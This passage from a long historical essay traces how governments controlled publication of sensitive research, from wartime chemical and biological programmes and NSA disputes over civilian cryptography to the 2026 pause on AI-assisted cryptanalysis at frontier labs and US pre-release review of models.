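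Secrecy could also do harm within hours. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship with a secret cargo of mustard bombs. Doctors did not know what was in the water, so they left many survivors in their soaked clothes. The gas caused more than 600 casualties, including 83 deaths.

Officials did release some of the research quickly. Doctors at Yale, working under an OSRD contract, noticed that a related compound, nitrogen mustard, destroyed white blood cells, and in 1942 they tried it on a patient with lymphoma. They published their results in 1946, and nitrogen mustard became one of the first cancer drugs. Doctors wanted that knowledge and could publish it without mentioning the chambers, but nobody with access to the files had a similar reason to publish what had happened to the test subjects.

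The Department of Veterans Affairs eased its rules for these claims in 1991. The 1993 report from the National Academies Press lists six conditions that the department accepted, including chronic bronchitis, emphysema and inflammation of the cornea, but no cancers. The Pentagon released the men from their secrecy orders in March 1993, when many had already died. In 2017 Congress ordered the department to reconsider claims it had rejected.

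### Camp Detrick and the safety cabinet

Scientists at Camp Detrick, which opened in 1943, grew the bacteria that cause anthrax and other diseases and studied how to spread them through the air. A small leak could therefore infect the people the programme depended on. The laboratory created a safety division and recorded infections and accidents. Arnold Wedum, a physician, ran its safety work from the 1940s until 1969.

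The records helped because most laboratory infections had no obvious cause, such as a cut finger or a broken flask. Detrick's staff sampled the air around routine tasks and found that emptying a pipette, running a blender or opening a tube could release droplets too small to see. Workers could not avoid breathing these in just by being careful, so the laboratory needed equipment to protect them.

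In 1943 a soldier named Hubert Kaempf built a prototype of what is now called a Class III cabinet. This is a gas-tight box with a window and long rubber gloves sealed to the wall, through which the worker reaches in. A fan keeps the pressure inside lower than in the room, so if a glove tears, air flows into the box instead of out. The exhaust passes through filters fine enough to trap bacteria. Anything else that leaves the box goes through a steriliser or a tank of disinfectant.

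Simpler cabinets have an open front and use a fan to draw air away from the worker's face. They are easier to use but less reliable, because a quick arm movement or a draught from a door can pull contaminated air back out. The type most common in hospitals and universities today also blows filtered air down onto the bench to keep the culture clean.

Detrick recorded 456 infections at work and three deaths, two of them from anthrax, from the start of the offensive programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The infection rate was below ten per million hours worked. Army historians regard this record as better than those of other laboratories of the time, but such comparisons are difficult because laboratories that look harder for infections find more of them.

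Some of the knowledge became public early. In January 1946 the War Department published a summary of the biological programme that reported 60 infections during the war. A book published in 1947 described Detrick's equipment for studying airborne infection. In 1953 Wedum published an article on laboratory safety in a public health journal. Methods for handling bacteria safely revealed little about how to make a weapon, so he could describe them before the rest of the programme was declassified.

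Wedum's meetings opened to outsiders more slowly. In April 1955, fourteen people from the Army's three biological warfare sites met at Detrick to compare safety problems, and all needed security clearances. The organizers added unclassified sessions in 1957. In 1964 the group met for the first time at a government laboratory outside the weapons programme, and by 1966 universities, hospitals and companies were sending people. The meetings grew into the American Biological Safety Association, founded in 1984. When the National Institutes of Health wrote rules for genetic engineering in 1976, it could require safety cabinets and procedures that already existed.

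Detrick was much less open about risks to people outside the base. Between 1949 and 1969 the Army carried out 239 open-air tests, some over American cities, and the public learned their extent only in 1977. Off San Francisco in 1950, it released a bacterium it thought was harmless. Doctors now know that the bacterium can infect people who are already ill. Residents had not agreed to the test and could not have told their doctors about it.

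### Whose safety, and who could publish

Detrick needed its microbiologists to stay healthy because it had trained them and could not easily replace them, and every infection interrupted the work. The men in the mustard gas chamber tests were recruits on short assignments, and the researchers had the data they wanted once the clothing failed. The two programmes had similar secrecy rules, but only Detrick had a practical reason to learn how to prevent injuries. Wedum could also publish what Detrick learned without exposing anything the Army wanted to hide, whereas an account of the mustard gas injuries would have revealed the tests.

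Radar complicates this explanation. The services needed healthy operators and published their studies from the start, yet they learned little about long-term exposure. Commanders wanted to know how close a technician could stand to an antenna, and the research stopped once they had an answer. Outsiders could read the papers but had no money to run the missing experiments, and the companies with the most exposed workers seldom paid for any.

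It also mattered that infections were easier to trace to the work than cancers were. Anthrax or brucellosis in a Detrick worker appeared within days or weeks, and a blood test could usually identify the organism. Cancer from X-rays or mustard gas takes years to develop and looks like any other cancer. To detect the link, the radar and chemical programmes would have had to record each person's exposure and follow their health long after they left the service, which neither did.

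## How was publication settled when civilian cryptography met the NSA?

Of the great wartime secrets, codebreaking was kept the longest. The US government explained the physics of the atomic bomb within days of using it, but the public did not learn for nearly thirty years that the Allies had read Germany's Enigma messages. Thousands of people had worked on this intelligence, called Ultra, at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. They kept quiet until 1974, when a former intelligence officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published a book about it.

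Colossus, an electronic machine that helped break the German high command's teleprinter cipher, also stayed secret. Ten were running by the end of the war. The British dismantled most of them and released the first photographs only in 1975. Until then, histories of computing usually began with ENIAC, an American machine that the Army unveiled in 1946. Some of the knowledge still spread through people, as it had with radar. Max Newman, whose section at Bletchley used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester after the war, but he could not say what he had seen.

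A broken code is no longer useful to the people who broke it once its owners find out and change it, whereas radar still works when the enemy knows about it. Knowledge of cryptography also went out of date slowly. Some of the encoding equipment the United States was using in 1982 dated from soon after the war, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

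Most of the secret war projects on American campuses closed quickly after 1945, and nearly all universities then banned secret work, as MIT's former president recalled in Killian (1982), *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*. But the Army and Navy codebreaking organizations stayed in government, and in 1952 President Truman secretly created the National Security Agency (NSA) to take over their work. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. By the 1970s it had a near monopoly on American expertise in cryptography, and few people outside government wanted that expertise.

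### Public-key cryptography

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first, often by courier. An army could manage this, but it was impractical for a computer network linking thousands of strangers. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

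In a toy example, the numbers 2 and 11 can be public. Anna secretly chooses 3 and sends Ben 2³, which is 8. Ben secretly chooses 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends Anna the remainder, 5. Anna then raises 5 to the power of 3 and divides by 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. Ben raises 8 to the power of 4 and divides by 11, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, but an eavesdropper has seen only 8 and 5. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody in 1976 knew a practical way to work back to the secret choices.

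Diffie and Hellman also proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they hold and which is needed to decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. When *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people asked MIT for the technical report.

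The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would realize how weak their existing ones were. It also feared that published research would reveal clues about American codes. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in an account of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, quotes an internal NSA history on the Diffie–Hellman method: "NSA regarded the technique as classified. Now it was out in the open." The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen secret material. It still treated their idea much as the Atomic Energy Act treats weapons data, although no such law existed for cryptography.

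### The same discovery in secret

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis worked out by 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, and called it "non-secret encryption". Clifford Cocks found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. GCHQ announced none of this until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

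The public therefore waited two to six years longer than necessary, depending on which step is counted. The commercial loss was probably small, since few businesses had computer networks to protect in 1973. The three mathematicians lost more, because other people received the credit and the prizes for over two decades.

Secrecy also limited what anyone did with the idea. As far as is publicly known, GCHQ did not use it before the academics rediscovered it. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and which the British work had not included. Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, that public-key cryptography and digital signatures are now the foundation of most security protocols in regular use.

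### The letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing on encryption might break arms export laws, because the regulations counted cryptography as a weapon. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and gave his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become the agency's director on the day Meyer wrote, denied that the NSA was behind the letter. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

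Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the war, but argued that businesses now needed cryptography too, and that leaving their computers unprotected would itself threaten national security.

Schwartz thought publication was legal. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to apply to unclassified work on cryptography. A very broad reading of the arms export law might treat a public talk as an export, but he doubted that a prosecution on that basis would survive the First Amendment. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him.

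Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak three days later at a symposium at Cornell University. Schwartz advised against letting the students present, since Stanford did not employ them and might find it hard to justify paying their legal costs. On 10 October Merkle and Pohlig stood silently on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and nobody was prosecuted.

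### The secrecy orders of 1978

The government had clearer power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. About six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order, which still carried the wartime penalties. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how he could appeal.

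A second order stopped a group of inventors, most of them from Seattle, from selling a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. They called it the "phasorphone" and planned to charge about $100. Time reported that the NSA had offered them research contracts and then consulting jobs, and that they had refused both.

NSA officials disagreed about whether to classify the scrambler. The research and communications security directorates saw no reason to, and one senior official pointed out that it relied on well-known techniques. The directorate that intercepted foreign signals wanted a secrecy order. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security", according to an internal NSA history quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

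The inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cases. Unlike the wartime inventors, these inventors could embarrass the government just by saying it had silenced them. The Patent Office withdrew the order on Davida's invention in June 1978 and the order on the scrambler in October.

### Inman's appeal and the study group

Inman went to California to find out why academics cared about cryptography. He recalled that governments then bought almost all encryption equipment and that the only other early customers were drug dealers. Researchers told him that commercial computers would soon need protection and that the government would not provide it.

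An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's history, because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. In 1979 Inman publicly appealed to researchers, warning that unrestrained discussion of cryptology would damage the NSA's ability to read foreign messages and protect American secrets.

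The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of every paper on cryptography and rejected it, partly because none of them had sought the security clearances they would have needed to judge whether secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead:

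- The NSA would consult the technical societies, announce which subjects concerned it, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts.
- Authors would submit a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
- The NSA would reply promptly and explain any requested cuts, changes or delays as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
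- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Submission was voluntary, so authors who expected trouble could avoid review, which makes the low number of objections weaker evidence that the research was harmless.

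The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and thought this would become more likely as companies drew more people into the field. Also, because the NSA received papers at the same time as journals did, other experts might already have read a paper by the time the NSA objected.

Authors used the system for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Breit's voluntary committee of 1940 soon ran short of papers to review, but the cryptographers were building a permanent civilian field, and each new commercial use gave more of them a reason to publish.

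### Grants and standards

The NSA had more influence over research grants and technical standards. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept an objection without reasons. By then, the NSA had missed its best chance to object. It had approved an earlier grant, which Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to the NSA's internal history.

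In 1980 the NSA told the foundation that publishing the likely results of new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that the NSA fund the two men instead. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The foundation funded him itself, but required him to report anything that might need classification and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, so it objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

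The government also needed a standard encryption method for banks and other businesses. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final version had 1/256 as many keys to search as IBM's original. In 1979 Inman called the claim that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Declassified records have since shown that his denial was misleading at best.

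Inman later said that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because foreign users were slow to adopt strong encryption. He had also come to share Hellman's concern about unprotected companies, especially after hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter. If he were deciding again, he said, he would want to know how quickly good encryption could reach the market. Hellman came to think that he had been right about the need for cryptography but had published partly out of ego, without seriously considering the dangers.

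### The Corson report

By 1982 officials were worried about more than cryptography. The Soviet Union was acquiring American technology for its armed forces, and some officials wanted to restrict unclassified university research. The Defense Department and the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the Academy's panel.

Corson's panel accepted that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal of technology, but found that open university research had contributed little of it. It argued that the country was safer if its scientists stayed ahead than if they hid their results, because they needed one another's criticism and ideas to stay ahead. The panel concluded that almost all university research should be unrestricted, and that the government should classify the small part that needed secrecy.

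The panel also recognized a few grey areas where it would allow limited controls on unclassified research. A technology had to meet all four conditions: it was developing quickly, it had a direct military use, sharing it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit, and no country with weaker controls could supply it. In those cases, a contract could require researchers to send papers to the funding agency when they submitted them to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but could not order them.

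This resembled the cryptography system, but Wallerstein, who worked for the panel, doubted the model would transfer easily. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, and one government agency understood their work thoroughly. In most other fields, the government would find it much harder to tell which papers were dangerous.

### NSDD-189

In 1985, President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government must use classification if national security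 requires control.

Under the directive, an agency has to decide whether a project needs classification before it awards the money. Researchers can know the terms before they start, and a university that bans secret work can decline the grant. The directive did not allow the grey-area contracts that Corson's panel had proposed. The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the policy as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critical article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

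The protection is limited. It does not cover privately funded or proprietary research, industrial development or product design. Agencies must also keep reviewing projects for possible classification, so open research can become secret after it has begun. A president can replace the directive without asking Congress. The directive also permits any restriction already provided for by statute, including those in export law.

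The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities. Under the guidance, officials are to presume that basic research and on-campus applied research count as fundamental, and to avoid publication reviews unless a law or regulation requires them.

Recent controls mostly concern whom researchers work with. Rules from the renamed Department of War (2026) still use the 1985 definition of fundamental research, but they bar spending its money on such research with organizations on any of thirteen lists. These include Chinese military companies and firms under sanctions. Researchers do not lose funding solely for having written a paper with someone from a listed organization. Universities persuaded Congress to leave a broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, out of the defence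 act for fiscal 2026, according to APLU's *Washington Update* (2026).

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with Chinese organizations, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026). That month the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that American research "remains open", but called for automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. An American scientist can therefore publish a result that anyone in China can read, but may lose military funding for working on it with a listed Chinese laboratory.

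### Export controls in the 1990s

The exception for statutes mattered greatly in cryptography because the arms export rules still treated encryption as a weapon. The rules covered technical information as well as products. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials could treat a talk at an open meeting in the United States as an export if foreigners might hear it.

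For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Netscape sold a stronger version in the United States, but many companies did not want to maintain two products and sold the weak one to everybody. The export controls therefore also weakened encryption there, even though no law restricted its domestic use.

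Export controls could not contain knowledge of cryptography. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that used public-key cryptography to protect email. It soon appeared abroad, and federal authorities investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In February 1996 the State Department exempted Americans from the rules when they travelled with encryption software on their laptops, according to EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*.

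Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed that source code was protected speech. The appeals court decided to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, so the courts never finally settled the question, as in the case of *The Progressive*.

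Online commerce needed strong encryption by then, and foreign companies were already selling it. The NSA had come to accept looser export rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The weakened encryption outlasted the policy because software makers had built it into their products and never removed it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make a visitor's browser use them.

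## How far has the US government mobilized AI research?

The NSA accepted strong civilian encryption in the late 1990s. In the autumn of 2026 it asked three frontier labs to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and by early December all three had reportedly done so. That request is the closest the US government has come to directing AI research as it directed physics during World War II. Outside cryptography, companies still pay for most of the research and decide what to work on. The government has more power over which finished models they may release than over the research itself.

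| Question | War research under OSRD | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The government, by contract | Investors and customers, including the government |
| Who chooses the problems? | A government committee | The companies, with cryptography as the main exception |
| Who employs the researchers? | Universities and companies | Companies |
| What is secret? | Most weapons research, by law | Most of the companies' methods, by their own choice, and some findings about encryption |
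| Is there a deadline or an end? | The end of the war | None for AI as a whole |

The two columns differ least on employment. OSRD also left scientists on the payrolls of universities and companies and controlled their work through contracts, so the government could mobilize AI research without hiring anyone away from the labs.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this to show how common the comparison has become. It also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

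The commission's plan looked more like OSRD than its name suggested. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill AI orders before any others. The measures that followed were narrower than the plan.

In an executive order on 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, and to use it to train AI models for research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December 2025, the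 department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Here the government does choose the problems, but they are problems in other sciences that AI might help solve. The mission does not direct how the frontier labs build their own models. An executive order can't provide new money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. Bush's lawyers would have recognized the clause that required the department to write rules on who would own and license any inventions and how to protect its partners' trade secrets.

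The War Department is mainly a customer. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects, on subjects such as drone swarms and battle planning, each with one leader and a tight schedule. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Future contracts were to let the department use AI for any lawful purpose, so that suppliers could not add their own restrictions. Despite its crash-programme language, the memo speeds up the use of models that companies have already built for other customers, whereas OSRD mostly had to invent its equipment first.

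In October 2026 Trump created a body to coordinate federal work on AI, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), Clayton's fellow members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The four named members come from law and business, whereas Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, was an engineer, and scientists chose most of its projects. The new body has no announced research budget and no list of problems to solve. A week before creating it, Trump said that the heads of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

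### Control over which models come out

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

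The government may have intervened more often than the public knows. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than anyone has disclosed, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name or count the models, or identify his sources, so readers cannot tell whether the two models Anthropic withdrew in June are among them.

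These powers resemble the wartime secrecy orders on patents more than OSRD. A company spends its own money on an invention it chose to make, and then an official keeps it off the market. The wartime orders also silenced the inventor, often for years, whereas Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and could keep working. But an inventor in 1942 received a letter under a published statute, while in early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing framework worked, The Information reported.

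### The cryptography pause

As late as July 2026, a frontier lab could announce a new attack on encryption much as a university would. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

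Other findings did affect systems in use, and the labs took those to the government. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, in the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause.

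The fullest account of what happened next is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. It says all three companies paused work at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused its work recently.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged everyone responsible for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the discoveries to leading AI companies. The agency did not say which methods the discoveries had weakened. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince,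 who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect most websites and messages. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

Even this limited disclosure had effects. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 percent of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Google announced that it would stop recognizing one common type of elliptic-curve certificate from mid-March. Any foreign laboratory could also infer from the notice that there was something to find. Henry Smyth faced the same difficulty with his 1945 report on the atomic bomb, when the most valuable fact, that the bomb worked, was already public.

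The NSA had good reason to speak anyway. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means. Changing the encryption later cannot protect messages already copied, so each month of delay exposes more messages.

### Did the companies really stop?

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

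The statement says, in the present tense, that the companies test what their models can do in cryptography, and calls this best practice. It does not mention a pause. When Reuters asked about the pause, OpenAI referred Reuters to the statement. VandeHei, whose article appeared the same day as the Reuters report, wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

The accounts are consistent if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing each model before release, though none of them says this. The mathematical papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November don't settle the matter, because the research may have been finished before the pause began. In their statement, the two companies say those papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported. The evidence for a pause at all three companies therefore comes mainly from two anonymous people, though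 earlier reports in The Information and The New York Times also suggest a pause, and no company has denied it.

### The rules the NSA is considering

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies a set of proposed rules with three main parts:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed codebreaking.
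- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

Reuters could not find out whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns or controls, so it does not cover mathematics that a company discovers with its own staff and money. Congress made an exception for atomic weapons in 1946, but Admiral Inman could not get a similar law for cryptography in the late 1970s. Officials might rely on export controls, as they did in June, or write the rules into contracts that the labs want to keep.

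Under the voluntary review of 1981, an author could ignore the NSA's advice and publish. A clearance rule would apply much earlier, by limiting who may do the research. Reuters reports that companies often need clearances for sensitive government work, but officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The labs employ cryptographers from many countries, and one source said some of them might lose access to their own work. If the government adopts the clearance rule, it will be the strictest American control on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

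### Altman, Goldwasser and the case for waiting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast released on 6 December that US officials were right to claim the power to decide who may see findings in cryptography and when. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as expecting officials to set "the plan and the rules of engagement". He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, and did not extend the point to the rest of OpenAI's research.

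The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) accepts much of this in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She welcomes closer coordination between the labs and security agencies, and agrees that discoverers should hold back details while others repair their systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so research that finds weaknesses also shows which methods are safe to adopt. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, but Corson's panel made the same argument in 1982.

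Altman shares her second premise. He told the podcast that he expected many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current systems. If he is right, a pause can only delay this, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do during it.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Some estimates in the Reuters report put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to cryptography, then by early March Chinese labs could match what American models could do in December, before even the two companies that found the weaknesses have finished protecting themselves. The pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, one source told Reuters. But the gap in general ability may be a poor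 guide to the gap in cryptography. Finding such a weakness also takes a great deal of computing power and people who know where to look, while a rival who steals the result needs neither.

The risk of theft is therefore the best argument for the pause. Spies cannot steal a discovery that a lab has not made, and VandeHei points out that the labs police their own security, which gives officials reason to doubt how well they guard their secrets. But that risk justifies a small, well-guarded team better than a halt. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further work to go to a small team coordinating with the agency.

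Critics also doubt whether the NSA is the right body to receive the findings. The agency also reads foreign communications, so it could want to leave a weakness unrepaired to exploit it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. The agency's first public act here was defensive, telling people to replace the weak methods. It has not said whether it is using the findings in the meantime.

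### China's mobilization

China's leaders talk about mobilization more openly than American leaders do. A 2017 State Council plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to apply the "whole-nation system" to AI. The term means concentrating the country's resources on one goal, and Chinese officials associate it with the atomic bomb and satellite programmes of the 1960s. A state-backed AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, started that year, and in August the State Council set targets for spreading AI through most of the economy by 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. American AI researchers face no such restriction. Even so, private companies such as DeepSeek and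 Alibaba employ many of China's leading researchers and build its best-known models. They also release many of those models for anyone to download, which the leading American labs seldom do. China's models have therefore been more open so far, even though its government directs the AI industry more. That could change quickly if Beijing decided that a model was too useful to release, and the NSA's notice has given it a reason to think about cryptography in particular.

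### Secrecy the companies chose

In 1940 the government imposed secrecy on people who expected to publish, such as the academic physicists at the Rad Lab. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, had stopped publishing their most important methods before any official asked them to.

The change took only a few years. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and competitors could use it at once. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its paper gave the model's size and described the training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the computing power and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months.

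This is industry's old exception to the norm of sharing that Merton described. AI is unusual in how much of the field's most advanced research has moved into industry. The universities that supplied OSRD with its best people can't afford to train the largest models.

Commercial secrecy is weaker than classification. A company can lift it whenever that suits the business, and can show its methods to a partner or an auditor under contract. An employee who gives away a trade secret risks a lawsuit and, in serious cases, prosecution, but someone who moves to a rival lab can legally bring a good deal of general knowledge. The public could not buy a radar set in 1943, but outsiders today can buy access to AI models and test how they behave without knowing how they work.

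This makes it harder to say what a mobilization would change. If the government classified a training method that a lab already kept secret, few outsiders would notice a difference. The loss would be in what the labs still share: models that anyone can use, safety research, and results in mathematics and other sciences. The end of a mobilization would also be different. The armed services could release radar to physicists and companies eager to publish it, but a frontier lab freed from government secrecy would still have commercial reasons not to publish.

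### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

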